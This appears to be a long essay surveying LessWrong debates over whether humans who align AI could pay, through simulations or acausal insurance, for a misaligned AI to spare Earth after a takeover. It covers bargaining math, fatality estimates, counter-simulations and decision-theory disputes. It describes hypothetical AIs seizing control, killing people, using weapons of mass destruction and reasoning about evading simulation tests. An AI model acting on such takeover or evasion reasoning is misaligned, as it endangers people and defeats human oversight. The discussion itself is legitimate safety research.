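| 1 in a billion | About 10 times everything they have | About 1 in a billion |

The premium is small until p becomes nearly as small as the payout. In the last row, the winners don't have enough resources to cover a payout of one part in 100 million, which is about 10¹⁴ stars if 10²² are within reach. They could still secure one star in each losing world by giving up a billion of their own, or one ten-trillionth of what they have.

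People dispute the value of p, and the AI's estimate matters as much as the humans' own. Pi-rogers noted that people might give themselves a 10 percent chance of success, while an AI might later find that they had chosen the same bad plan in almost every branch. The post's remedy is for a large group of researchers to choose their plan with a quantum random number generator, so that different branches try different plans. If they chose with equal probability among a thousand plans and one of them would work, p would be at least 0.001. A commenter pointed out that this assumes the alternatives cover many more possibilities than the plan most people think best. The commenter also doubted that randomizing would help if the AI put humanity's chance at 10⁻²⁵. With p that low, the winners could get only about a thousandth of a star in exchange for everything they had.

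Insurance doesn't raise humans' expected share of resources, but it can be well worth buying. Suppose p is 0.1 and humans' utility is the square root of their share. A payout of one part in 100 million adds 0.9 × √0.00000001 = 0.00009 to their expected utility. The premium of nine parts in 100 million subtracts only about 0.0000000045, about 1/20,000 as much, because a small loss matters little to people who own nearly everything.

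The same calculation suggests that the post is too pessimistic about AIs with increasing returns, which value each extra unit of resources more than the one before. The author concludes that these AIs would not cooperate at all, because they like risk and already face the largest risk possible, with everything in some worlds and nothing in others. But this argument assumes that the trade leaves the AI's average resources unchanged, and the winners could offer a premium large enough to raise them. If p is 0.2, an AI whose utility is the square of its share would agree to a payout of one part in 100 million in exchange for a premium of about 0.028 percent. An AI with linear returns would accept a premium about 7,000 times smaller, but the winners have enough resources to provide either.

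### Dividing the gains

Larger deals depend more on how each side values resources. Suppose again that p is 0.2, and that a deal gives humans the same share, c, in every world. The payout is then c and the premium is 1 − c.

If both sides have linear returns, whatever one gains on average the other loses. The only share both would accept is 0.2, which leaves each no better off than before.

If humans value resources by their square root and the AI has linear returns, both can gain from a deal. Without one, humans have a 20 percent chance of getting the whole universe, for an expected utility of 0.2. A constant share c gives them a utility of √c, which is at least 0.2 when c is at least 0.04, so they would accept a guaranteed 4 percent of the universe instead. The AI expects 0.8 without a deal and 1 − c with one, so it would accept any c up to 0.2. Both would therefore accept any share from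 4 to 20 percent.

If the AI also values resources by their square root, it will give up some expected resources to avoid risk. It compares √(1 − c) with 0.8 and accepts any c up to 0.36.

The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the single deal from such a range that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each would have had without a deal. When both sides use square roots, this means maximizing (√c − 0.2) × (√(1 − c) − 0.8), which gives a share of about 0.18. This table shows the results of the same method for the other cases.

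| How humans value resources | How the AI values resources | Constant shares for humans that both accept | Nash bargaining gives humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly | Linearly | 0.2 only | No gain to divide |
| By square root | Linearly | 0.04 to 0.2 | 0.11 |
| By square root | By square root | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Linearly | By square root | 0.2 to 0.36 | 0.28 |

In the last row, humans end up with more resources on average than they would have had without the trade. Matolcsi conceded that insurance is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, whose returns are linear. He is right if the AI's returns are also linear, but if they diminish, utilitarian humans could in effect sell insurance to the AI and gain on average. The limit of p on humans' expected share therefore doesn't apply to every AI. For an AI that values resources by their square root, the limit is 2p − p², which is almost twice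 p when p is small, so a tiny chance of aligning AI still gives humans at most a tiny expected share.

Two linear parties can also gain if they want different kinds of resource. LessWrong's wiki article *Acausal Trade* describes two algorithms, one of which benefits mainly from time and the other mainly from space. Either might end up in an environment with plenty of the resource it can hardly use, and both do better on average if each runs the other when that happens. If humans and an AI wanted different things from the same galaxy, they might be able to share it with each giving up less than these figures imply.

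None of this helps if humans have increasing returns to resources. In a 2022 comment that Matolcsi later quoted, Soares guessed that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, partly because people enjoy each other's company. If humans valued resources by the square of their share, they would refuse any constant share below about 0.45, while an AI with linear returns would offer no more than 0.2. Wei Dai raised a related doubt in the comments under Matolcsi's post. People's returns to money diminish today partly because they spend it on means to other ends and use up the best opportunities first. He didn't expect this to hold for future utilitarians spending resources on what they ultimately value.

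### Borch's rule for sharing risk

Economists worked out the principle behind the constant shares by studying reinsurance, in which insurance companies pass risks on to one another. In *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* (1962), Karl Borch asked when companies have exchanged risks so well that none could gain without another losing.

Applied to humans and an AI, his condition is that there must be fixed positive numbers k and m such that, in every possible world,

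k × (humans' marginal utility) = m × (the AI's marginal utility).

A party's marginal utility is the value it places on one more unit of resources. Suppose that humans would value an extra star a thousand times as much as the AI in losing worlds, but only half as much as the AI in winning worlds. Both could then do better if the AI gave up stars in losing worlds and received more in winning worlds. Both can keep gaining from such swaps until the ratio of their marginal utilities is the same in every world.

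An AI with linear returns has the same marginal utility in every world. Under Borch's rule, humans must then have the same marginal utility in every world too, so if their returns diminish, they must receive the same amount in each. Borch (1985) generalizes this in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums*, where the market's risk tolerance is the sum of its members' tolerances. A party that is indifferent to risk has infinite tolerance and should carry all the risk.

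When both sides value resources by their square root, the rule instead keeps the ratio between their holdings constant. This makes no difference if every world contains the same total. But suppose misaligned AIs expand sooner and reach 20 percent more resources than the winners do. An AI with linear returns would keep the extra and leave humans the same amount as in the winning worlds, while an AI with square-root returns would give humans the same fraction, and so 20 percent more.

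Borch assumes that all the companies agree on the probabilities, which he thinks is reasonable in a reinsurance market where nobody hides information. But parties in separate worlds cannot compare their estimates. If humans thought p was 0.2 and the AI thought it was 0.001, the AI would demand about 250 times the premium humans expected to pay.

His rule also doesn't determine which efficient deal the parties will choose. Borch found that they would not generally reach an efficient deal by trading at market prices and would have to negotiate, and he suggested analysing the negotiation as a cooperative game. Humans and an AI in different worlds can't negotiate, so each has to guess which deal the other has in mind.

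In *Optimal risk exchanges* (1979), Bühlmann and Jewell propose singling out one deal by also requiring that no company profit at the others' expense in the long run. Pi-rogers applies essentially the same standard by giving each side what it would have had on average, so humans get a share of 0.2 when p is 0.2.

If the AI has linear returns, the fair split's human share of 0.2 leaves it with exactly what it would have had on average without a deal, so humans get all of the benefit and the AI has no reason to prefer the deal to none. Nash's method would give humans only 0.11 in this case. The fair split is a more natural compromise when both parties dislike risk, although it still gives humans slightly more than the 0.18 that Nash's method would.

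The same split appears in proposals for ordinary bargaining between humans and AI systems. *Agenda*, a research plan for trading with partly misaligned AIs, describes an AI that has a 99.9 percent chance of winning a conflict with humanity and offers to leave humans 0.1 percent of the reachable universe if they give up the rest without a fight. The two sides can talk, and neither knows for certain who would win, so even causal reasoners have grounds to agree. Avoiding the damage of a conflict can also make the deal worthwhile even if both have linear returns. Under updateless insurance, the AI would instead have to give up resources after it had already won.

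### Habryka's multiplier

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, accepted in the comments under Matolcsi's post that arguments for this kind of trade work, but he thought they mattered less than their defenders believed. He described trade as something that might multiply humanity's success without changing which worlds are better than others. He thought pessimists about alignment should not become more optimistic because of game theory, since a species that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to trade. If humans do succeed, they can spread their planets across more branches, but they will own fewer planets after giving some to the AIs.

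He is right about resources whenever the AI has linear returns, as the limit of p shows. The multiplier applies to how much humans value the resources. Suppose they value resources by their square root and receive the same share, p, whether they win or lose. Insurance then raises their expected utility from p to √p. If p is 0.2, expected utility rises to 0.45, a multiple of about 2.2. If p is 0.01, it rises to 0.1, a multiple of 10. Humans with poor chances get the larger multiplier but still end up worse off than humans with good chances.

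Habryka also doubted that these arguments could change what anyone should do now, because people who want bargaining power should still try to gain as much control over the future as they can. The square-root example mostly supports this, since raising p is worthwhile with or without insurance. Without insurance, raising p by 0.01 is worth 0.010 whether p starts at 0.10 or 0.50. With insurance, it is worth 0.015 starting from 0.10 and 0.007 starting from 0.50.

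Pi-rogers suggested trying to ensure that if an AI does turn out misaligned, it has diminishing returns. In the table above, this would raise the result of Nash bargaining from 0.11 to 0.18 for humans who value resources by their square root. Pi-rogers thought there was a compelling case that this mattered more than raising the chance of alignment, and also wondered, with far less confidence, whether speeding up AI development might be good if the AI would save people now alive.

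The multiplier argument does not settle whether people survive. If p is 0.1, a payout of one part in 100 million leaves the expected share at 10 percent. But if that payout stops misaligned AIs from killing everyone, humans survive in every world instead of one in ten.

Habryka had doubts about this use of resources. He expected that sparing the people already on Earth would take more than a trivial amount of the AI's resources. He also thought that winners who wanted more people to experience surviving could do this more easily in their own world, by simulating the early Earth or building a copy of it. He added that he could win any argument about AI by the same method. For example, if somebody predicted that AI would advance suddenly, he could promise to simulate so many Earths where it advanced slowly that almost everyone would find themselves in one.

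Greenblatt replied that insurance could save lives in the ordinary sense, even for people who care only about a single real world and give no weight to simulations. The AI in that world would act differently because of its predictions about the winners, and the people it spared would be the ones already living there. He thought most of the disagreement was about how likely a misaligned AI was to spare people after taking over.

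They also disagreed about how much survival would be worth without control of the future. Habryka considered the death of billions vastly less bad than the destruction of humanity's whole future, and thought most people would agree. Greenblatt also cared mostly about the long-term future, but he wasn't sure most people would see it as a catastrophe if the AI eventually left humans in control of the Earth and the solar system.

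## September 2024: Matolcsi proposes buying Earth's survival with planets from other worlds

In September 2024, Yudkowsky estimated how much energy a superintelligent AI would give up by sparing the Earth. His argument appeared in a Twitter thread and as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could keep the Earth alive by leaving a hole in them, and would lose only that fraction of its energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77. Yudkowsky argues that an AI won't spare the Earth just because the loss would be small, as Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford to.

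He also doubted that humans could earn the money. Arnault might enjoy an Oreo, but he won't pay $77 for yours if he can get one for less elsewhere. Some people expect humans to be protected by comparative advantage, the economic law that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each wants 30 of both, they need 26 and 50 hours of work on their own. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45. But the calculation assumes that both populations go on existing. When cars arrived, many horses could no longer earn the cost of their hay and went to glue factories. An AI could likewise get more from the Earth's sunlight by using it directly than by trading with the people who live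 there.

Yudkowsky was answering people who thought the size of the solar system would keep humans safe. If an AI wanted humans alive, the solar system's size would hardly matter, because eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If it didn't, humans' small needs would give it no reason to keep them alive rather than use the same resources for something else. Similarly, Arnault could give away $77 only about 2.2 billion times before he ran out of money, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things he could spend $77 on.

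Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* thought Arnault was a poor example, because he has given around $100 million to charity and because humans would be asking to keep something they already have. Another commenter imagined a future AI replying that all the AI models before it would want planets too, and asking why humans had a better claim. The AI might spare humans because it cares slightly about them, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued, or because somebody pays it to. One commenter compared humanity to a work of art that costs a dollar a year to store and that a stranger may someday want to buy. On 29 September 2024, Dávid Matolcsi posted a proposal for paying the AI to spare Earth, using planets from other worlds.

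### Ten planets for one

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, the buyers are humans in the winning worlds. Once they have spread across much of the universe, they run many simulations of societies that are about to build a powerful AI. The simulations only have to fool a young AI that is just clever enough to take over. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, the winners could use real planets under a fake sky and let life evolve on them.

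When a misaligned AI takes over a simulated world, the winners watch what it does and give it ten planets in their own universe if it meets their conditions. It must prevent anyone from building a rival AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then change its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation, and without running tests to find out.

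As in Nelson's scheme, a real AI that had just taken over couldn't rule out being one of the simulated ones. Suppose it wants paperclips and assigns probability q to being in a simulation. If it spares humans, it gains ten planets with probability q and loses one with probability 1 − q, so it should spare them if q is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. It may later conclude that its world is real, after settling more of the universe than anyone would simulate, but by then it will already have bound itself to leave the Earth alone.

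Matolcsi said he would reduce the AI's reward in proportion to the number of people it killed while taking over. He would still give it two planets if it left some humans permanently alive and free, or if it killed everyone but ran their scanned minds in a virtual world. An AI could get ten more planets by improving the Earth in ways its inhabitants didn't mind.

Matolcsi hoped to get much more from an AI that cared only about its own survival or about completing one limited task. The winners would guarantee the AI's survival if it handed power to an aligned successor that protected it. They would give it a 50 percent chance of survival if it only spared humans, and at most 25 percent if it did neither. A commenter objected that anyone else able to run simulations could make the AI a similar offer, and Matolcsi agreed that this part of the plan would probably fail.

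Other AIs might want something the winners would be unwilling to provide. Matolcsi imagined one that loved hunting foxes, and suggested offering it thirty planets instead of ten if it would accept robot foxes. He thought a decent compromise might be impossible with some AIs, and that these would probably destroy the Earth.

### Answers to Soares

Matolcsi designed the plan to avoid the faults that Soares had found in earlier schemes.

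| What Soares rejected | Why he thought it would fail | What Matolcsi changed |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers today raise the AI in simulations | The AI would know when it had reached the real world | The simulators have a universe's resources and the help of superintelligent AI |
| Humans ask for half the universe and return a little of it as a reward | The AI would do better by keeping everything | Humans ask for one planet, and humans in other worlds pay ten |
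| Humans punish copies of an AI that betrays them | LDT agents refuse threats | An AI that refuses still gets a server to run on |
| Humans ask the AI to create what they truly value | Specifying this is about as hard as alignment | Humans ask mainly to be left alone |

For the last of these, the AI would still need to predict what the winners would reward. Matolcsi thought this would be fairly easy for a system that had learned in training to predict what people approve of. He also thought the request was simple enough that small mistakes wouldn't ruin it.

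Soares also saw no reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans. Matolcsi replied that an AI wondering who would simulate the Earth at this moment would think first of the civilization's descendants. Those might be humans or a misaligned AI, but he thought humans had at least as much reason as the AI to run such simulations. He published the plan partly so that a future AI could read it and learn that some people meant to carry it out.

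One commenter asked why a paperclip maximizer wouldn't also run simulations and reward young AIs for making paperclips. Matolcsi answered that he would give up a galaxy in a world where humans won to save the Earth in one where they lost. An AI that values every planet equally has no special interest in the Earth, so he expected few AIs to outbid humans for it.

### The cost of sparing people

The AI might lose more than a planet by sparing humans. The quickest way to start spreading through space could be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for probes, which would kill everyone. If the AI built more slowly to keep people alive, the expansion of the universe would carry some galaxies out of reach. Matolcsi cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses three galaxies, or about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe.

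The AI would lose more from the delay if aliens are expanding towards us and would take the territory first. Matolcsi argued that the nearest such civilization is probably at least 100 million light-years away, since otherwise one would already have taken the Earth. He concluded that a year's delay would lose at most one part in 100 million. That may be slightly too low, because if aliens surrounded the AI at that distance, a year's delay could shrink the radius of its territory by one part in 100 million, and so its volume by about three parts in 100 million. He thought the winners could easily raise one part in 10 million, which would still cover this larger loss. If they divided the universe equally among the eight billion people now alive, 80 of them would own one part in 100 million.

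Greenblatt agreed with most of the plan but thought a few planets would be too few. He thought the winners would have to offer between one part in a billion and one part in 10 million of their resources. A year later, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he lowered his estimate of how much the AI would lose by keeping people alive, guessing that it would be delayed by less than a month. On Ord's figures, a one-month delay would lose the AI about one part in 60 billion of its resources.

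| Source | Assumption | Share of reachable resources |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, cited by Matolcsi | One year's delay, no competing aliens | 1 in 5 billion |
| Matolcsi | One year's delay, aliens at least 100 million light-years away | At most 1 in 100 million |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | The AI already has nearly complete control | 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million |
| Greenblatt for Redwood Research, 2025 | The AI keeps the Earth habitable | Probably under 1 in a billion |
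| Greenblatt for Redwood Research, 2025 | The AI keeps people only as scanned minds | About 1 in a trillion |

An AI with only a weak reason to spare humans might choose a method that takes fewer resources. Greenblatt suggested that it could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. He also described cases where an AI might not make even a small sacrifice. An impatient AI might care far more about a month's delay than these figures imply, and one racing against other AIs could lose a large share of its resources by slowing down. Or the AI might never get round to sparing humans because it cared so little about it, just as human organizations often neglect very small priorities.

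Habryka thought the AI would have to give up much more to leave people alive, mainly because doing so could endanger its victory. During the extra year the AI would need to spread from a planet it couldn't fully use, someone might build a rival AI or an asteroid might hit. He thought the AI would more likely scan people's brains quickly and perhaps revive them a few years later.

Matolcsi replied that he would be surprised if the delay lasted more than a year. He argued that the AI could build its factories on Mars instead, and that it would probably want time to think anyway before launching probes it might lose control of. He accepted that the takeover could be very violent, but couldn't see why winning would require the AI to hunt down everyone in Argentina.

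Even a very small risk of defeat would be worse for the AI than the delay. On Ord's figures, an extra one-in-a-million chance of defeat is as bad for the AI as 5,000 years of delay, and ten times as bad as giving up the largest share in Greenblatt's range. Matolcsi's reply is convincing for an AI so powerful that people can hardly threaten it. It is weaker for one that is still fighting for control, and Greenblatt later added that changing how an AI took over would require giving up much more than one part in 10 million. Matolcsi conceded that an AI might use weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chance of being first to take over, since losing a few of its ten planets would matter very little by comparison.

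In his 2025 notes, Greenblatt guessed that about half of people alive would die if misaligned AIs took over, and put the chance of human extinction at around 25 percent. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagreed because he expected people to fight back. He thought they were unlikely to die passively as a side effect of industrial growth, and expected either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, survival depends more on what the AI does during the conflict, when influencing it would take the most resources.

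Another commenter suggested that the AI could keep humans alive until it was clever enough to work out whether anyone would compensate it for doing so, and kill them later if nobody would. That way, it wouldn't have to keep giving them sunlight for nothing, but it would still have to spare them during the takeover and the months that followed, which is probably most of the total sacrifice.

### Whether the number of simulations matters

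Soares thought the simulations added nothing to the plan. He imagined that humans win in one branch of reality in a billion, and that the winners simulate the AI a trillion times. An AI that counted its copies would think it was 1,000 times as likely to be in a simulation as in the real world. But a paperclip maximizer that cares about the whole multiverse wants the policy that produces the most paperclips across all branches, weighted by their measure. The winners control only a billionth of the total resources, and running more simulations doesn't give them any more to offer.

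Soares had at first misread the plan as a request for the whole universe, for which the winners could never offer enough. After Greenblatt corrected him, he accepted that they could make a worthwhile offer for a single planet if they had enough weight and gave enough in return. He still maintained that the simulations and their number made no difference.

Some simple algebra supports him in the case of a paperclip maximizer. Let p be the weight of the winning worlds, N the number of simulations in each, and R the number of planets the winners pay each simulated AI that spares its humans. An AI that counts its copies puts the odds of being in a simulation at pN to 1 − p. It would gain R planets if it is in one and lose one planet if it isn't, so it should spare humans if

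pNR > 1 − p.

An AI that ignores its copies and adds up planets across all worlds reaches the same condition, because N × R is the total number of planets the winners give. Matolcsi accepted that, for an AI that maximizes expected utility, a million simulations with ten planets each are worth the same as one simulation with ten million planets. The winners' resources and p still limit what they can offer, as in the earlier calculation of the premium.

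The number of copies could matter to an AI that cared about its own experiences or survival, since the winners could keep many copies running with very few resources. Soares regarded this version as another threat, because such an AI would be better off if nobody made the offer. Matolcsi said he would make sure that every AI he simulated was glad to have existed. Whether that answers Soares depends on what the AI values. An AI that wants as much total good experience as possible would benefit from the extra copies even if they got only a server, but one that cares about how its copies do on average may be worse off.

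### Counter-simulations

A commenter pointed out that a misaligned AI could also run simulations after taking over, to reassure its earlier self that it was probably in a world where it could safely ignore humans.

Suppose humans have a one in 1,000 chance of winning, and would run a million simulations if they won. That is an expected 1,000 simulations. If the AI runs 100,000 simulations in the worlds where it wins, its younger self can be about 99 percent sure that it isn't in one run by humans. The AI can reach this confidence with a tenth as many simulations as the humans because it wins much more often.

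The commenter doubted that such an arms race would happen, because a sensible decision theory would ignore the number of simulations. If Alice would probably beat Bob in a fight over a chocolate pie, they might agree that Bob gets a small share, roughly proportional to his chance of winning. Bob can't increase his share by promising to simulate Alice. Similarly, humans could expect a share roughly proportional to their chance of aligning AI, and if that share were only enough for one year of survival instead of a billion, they would get one year.

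Matolcsi didn't dispute the limit. He said he only wanted to trade part of that small share, and Greenblatt agreed that this should be enough to keep people alive. But Matolcsi didn't think the AI could easily cancel the offer with simulations of its own. Running them takes few resources, he argued, and the AI would need far more to outbid humans for the young AI's cooperation.

The condition above suggests that he was right about a paperclip maximizer. It can't reward its younger self with planets that it would have turned into paperclips anyway. Without a reward, the younger self gains nothing by killing humans in the AI's simulations. It can ignore those simulations and compare the one planet at stake in the real world with the ten at stake in each simulation run by humans.

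Counter-simulations are a more serious problem with an AI that wants to survive. Matolcsi noticed that such an AI could conquer the universe, simulate its own youth many times and let every copy live forever. He didn't know whether it would prefer this to handing power to an aligned successor. He still expected it to spare the people on Earth, since this would take few resources and improve its chances of survival if humans were running the simulation.

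### Why Matolcsi kept the simulations

Matolcsi thought his critics were "weirdly overconfident" that the first AI to take over would use UDT. He saw a decent chance that it would reason more like a causal decision theorist, one that took seriously the possibility that it was in a simulation but not the idea of trading with other worlds. Since running a million simulations would take few resources compared with the planets, he thought the winners might as well split the planets they were offering among the simulations to appeal to both kinds of AI.

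He also suggested ways to make the simulations more persuasive. The winners could simulate human societies that were worse at cooperating than ours, so that a real AI might suspect more capable humans had succeeded elsewhere. They could also simulate smaller universes, so that the AI might suspect the simulators were much richer than anyone in its own world. One commenter replied that these tricks would work only on an AI that used causal decision theory or was otherwise confused.

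Greenblatt thought that an AI so easily swayed by simulations would probably lose all its resources to others who used the same method. Soares objected that counting on an AI to be irrational in just the right way was no better than counting on it to be aligned, since people don't know how to produce either kind. This is a good objection to relying on the simulations, but it matters less if they take few resources and are added to an offer that would also appeal to an AI that reasons well.

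Greenblatt preferred prediction to simulation, partly for moral reasons. If the winners could predict what an AI would do without creating a conscious copy of it, they wouldn't have to put anyone through a simulated takeover. Matolcsi had wanted to fill his simulated worlds with actors or with people who had no inner experience, and to give an afterlife to any who could suffer. But he thought it about 50 percent likely that the winners would have to run some kind of simulation anyway to learn what different AIs valued and which would spare humans.

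The AI also has to predict what the winners would do. A commenter noted that it might not yet be able to do this during the takeover and just afterwards, when it would have to give up the most. If the AI's choice didn't depend on what the winners would do, they would have no reason to give it anything in return. A simulation might work better at that stage, because the AI would only need to suspect that it was in one.

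After reading the comments, Matolcsi said he would emphasize insurance more if he rewrote the post. Young civilizations don't yet know how likely they are to align their AI, or how large their universe is compared with others. In that version, they would in effect agree that those who succeeded and found themselves in a relatively large universe would rescue the rest. He expected the winners to carry this out much as in his original plan, and he still thought most people would find simulations easier to think about.

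## Which worlds could pay for humans, and whether they could find the right AI

Everything Matolcsi would offer an AI comes from the winners' resources, so his plan depends on p, the combined weight of the winning worlds. The earlier examples set p at 0.1 or 0.2, similar to the figures people give when asked how likely humans are to align AI. Soares thinks such answers are a poor guide to p.

### Confidence and branches

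In comments that Matolcsi quotes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares wrote that someone can be 20 percent confident of success without believing that 20 percent of the quantum branches starting from today succeed. Success might depend on small accidents that differ from branch to branch, or mostly on facts that are the same in all of them, such as how hard alignment is. Similarly, he wrote, there may be more than a one in a billion chance that something can exceed the speed of light, but nobody concludes that one photon in a billion does.

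Suppose chance decides whether alignment succeeds, and a fifth of branches win. An AI that takes over in one of the other branches can expect p to be 0.2. Suppose instead that alignment is either so easy that nearly every branch wins or so hard that nearly none does, with a 20 percent chance that it is easy. People should be as confident of success as in the first case, but an AI that has taken over can infer that alignment was almost certainly hard and that very few branches won. Soares guesses that our own situation is like this, with the outcome "grossly overdetermined" one way or the other.

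He illustrated how small p might be with a rough calculation. If success requires k independent coincidences, each with even odds, the winning branches have a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. For 75 coincidences, the weight is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³. When p is this small, the earlier payout limit of p/(1 − p) for an AI with linear returns is practically equal to p. The table assumes 10²² reachable stars.

| Coincidences needed | Weight of winning branches | Most that the winners could buy in each losing world |
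|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 in 1,000 | 10¹⁹ stars |
| 30 | About 1 in a billion | 9 trillion stars |
| 50 | About 1 in 10¹⁵ | 9 million stars |
| 75 | About 1 in 4 × 10²² | A quarter of a star |
| 100 | About 1 in 10³⁰ | Less than a hundred-millionth of a star |

Soares chose 75 because at roughly that many coincidences the winners would have to give up everything they own to provide one star. The plan could fail well before that, since at 27 coincidences the winners could no longer provide Greenblatt's suggested payout of one part in 100 million.

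### Close relatives and distant cousins

The number of coincidences depends on how long ago the winning branch separated from the losing one. At one extreme, Soares imagined people who have already seen the skies darken and heard the AI's factories approaching. The survivors most eager to rescue them would be the same people in branches that separated at the last minute, but hardly any such survivors exist, because by then almost no accident could save anyone. At the other extreme, the potential rescuers are all evolved species. Many of them may succeed, but they have an enormous number of failed species to rescue and no special reason to choose humans. An earlier separation therefore allows more survivors, but gives them more failures to rescue and less reason to choose humans.

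Matolcsi had argued in his post that there was no reason to start counting from today rather than 200 years ago. The AI would only have to believe that civilizations similar to ours sometimes succeed, and that people in them had the same idea. In the comments, he added that the winners have many failed branches to save, but there are also many winners, so only the ratio of successes to failures matters. He then took "last minute" to mean the last 60 seconds. When Greenblatt and Soares explained that it could mean years, he was surprised that Soares thought the outcome was so nearly fixed over that long a period.

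Counting branches from an earlier date helps only if distant winners are as willing as close ones to give up resources for us. Soares doubted that they would be, because they might prefer to save versions of themselves, and people can be very particular about who counts as the same person. He had watched a friend lose a quantum coin toss for a treat and mourn that somebody else, in the other branch, would get to eat it. Soares also doubted that the share of successful branches rises fast enough as the starting date moves back. Assuming that our civilization fails, he was sceptical that even 1 percent of the human branches since about 12,000 years ago succeed.

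They also disagreed about whether anything people decide now would help. Matolcsi thought our willingness to give up resources is evidence that similar people elsewhere are willing too, so our decision is part of what saves us. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter rescue someone and says they would do the same if they were big and strong. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for rescuers from a civilization very unlike ours, but thought it failed for branches containing genetic copies of people now alive, because the copies' decisions would be fairly strongly correlated with ours.

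### Whether one person's work could matter

Matolcsi and Greenblatt thought Soares's view of the odds was inconsistent with his choice of career. Matolcsi argued that if all the quantum accidents of the past 50 years together could change the chance of success by no more than 2⁻⁷⁵, Soares's life's work could not change it by more than that either, because one such accident could have led his parents to have a different child. By that reasoning, Soares would do more good by buying malaria bed nets.

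Soares answered that he had meant accidents over a few years, not over decades. Fifty years is long enough for different people to be born, which changes the odds a great deal. He did not know when the point of no return comes, and suggested that it might be weeks, months or years before the end.

Matolcsi didn't think a shorter period helped. In any year, somebody as important to the field as Soares might die, fall ill or lose their career to a scandal, so he estimated that the luckier branches get about a hundredth of a year more work from such people than the typical branch. If the average chance of success over all branches is 2⁻⁷⁵, the luckiest tenth can't average more than ten times that, or about 2⁻⁷², so the extra hundredth of a year can't add more than that to the chance of success. A full year would add about 100 times as much, still only about 2⁻⁶⁵. Matolcsi also named larger accidents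 that might change the outcome, such as a nuclear attack on Taiwan that halts chip production.

Greenblatt instead estimated how much a few quantum events could change the risk of an AI takeover. He supposed that Soares was 35, and that the risk would be one in 10 billion higher if Soares had never been born. A single quantum event 35 years ago could have prevented his birth, so one event can change the risk by one in 10 billion. 75 well-chosen events could surely change it by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. For a period of only ten years, Greenblatt imagined using about ten events to give Soares one extra week of work, perhaps by sparing him an illness. If Soares's career lasts 20 years, a week is about a thousandth of it, so the extra week would lower the risk by about one in 10 trillion.

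Soares replied that he wouldn't abandon a world just because its fate was already fixed, as long as he didn't know what that fate was. He argued that if alignment is feasible, people succeed because they do the work, even if people do it in almost every branch. His choices matter most in worlds where survival depends on them, and he allowed that today's odds of survival may be much better than 2⁻⁷⁵ in some worlds he considers plausible. But if the Earth is as doomed as it looks to him, he guessed that saving it now would take more than 75 coincidences. He said he hadn't thought about this in detail and was open to argument.

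His answer works because he is uncertain about which kind of world he is in. Suppose he thinks there is a 20 percent chance that nearly every branch succeeds, a 79 percent chance that only 2⁻⁷⁵ of them do, and a 1 percent chance that the outcome is finely balanced. That 1 percent could make his work worthwhile. But after a takeover, the odds are about 99 to 1 that the AI is in the second kind of world, where humans in closely related branches have nothing to offer. Greenblatt had noticed a version of this gap. His estimate averaged over different possible facts about alignment, and he wasn't sure how to turn it into a statement about branches.

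The dispute therefore leaves p unknown, but it does show that p can't be inferred from how confident people are. Even if Soares's critics are right, the plan is still in difficulty. A p of one in 10 billion is about four trillion times as large as 2⁻⁷⁵, yet Greenblatt called such odds rough for trade, and Matolcsi made a similar remark about one in a billion. At one in 10 billion, the winners would have to give up about a sixth of everything they own just to compensate AIs for a one-month delay at Ord's rate. The plan needs better odds, which probably means counting branches that separated from ours long ago. An AI that chose its policy before learning whether alignment was hard might still treat p as 0.2, and the proposals for insurance pools depend on this.

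### Finding the AI that killed everyone

Humans who succeeded at alignment and had enough resources would still need to know what a misaligned AI would want in return. Soares raised this problem in 2022, pointing out that a misaligned AI might want giant gold obelisks instead of paperclips.

One commenter under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* supposed that it takes 100 bits to specify which misaligned AI humans build. The winners would then have to simulate 2¹⁰⁰ possible AIs, or about 10³⁰. If they owed each AI ten planets, they would need a billion planets for every star within reach.

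Matolcsi replied that no single civilization would have to pay them all. Each could spin a "big quantum wheel", simulate whichever AI came up, and pay that one. If a certain AI takes over in a fraction f of the losing worlds, and the wheel picks it in the same fraction of winning worlds, it gives up (1 − p)f planets on average and gains pfR, where R is the number of planets the winners pay. The f cancels, which leaves the earlier condition for a single simulation,

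pR > 1 − p,

however many kinds of AI there are.

Another commenter illustrated the idea with resurrection. If someone tries to bring back a dead friend by generating a random file, they will almost certainly create a stranger. But people in other branches are also generating random files, and one of them will create the friend. If everyone looks after whoever they create, everyone gets resurrected somewhere.

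The wheel works only if it picks each AI about as often as that AI really arises. Suppose that it favours AIs that look plausible but never exist, so that each real AI comes up only 2⁻ᴺ times as often as it should. The condition becomes

pR > (1 − p)2ᴺ,

and every additional bit in N doubles the price.

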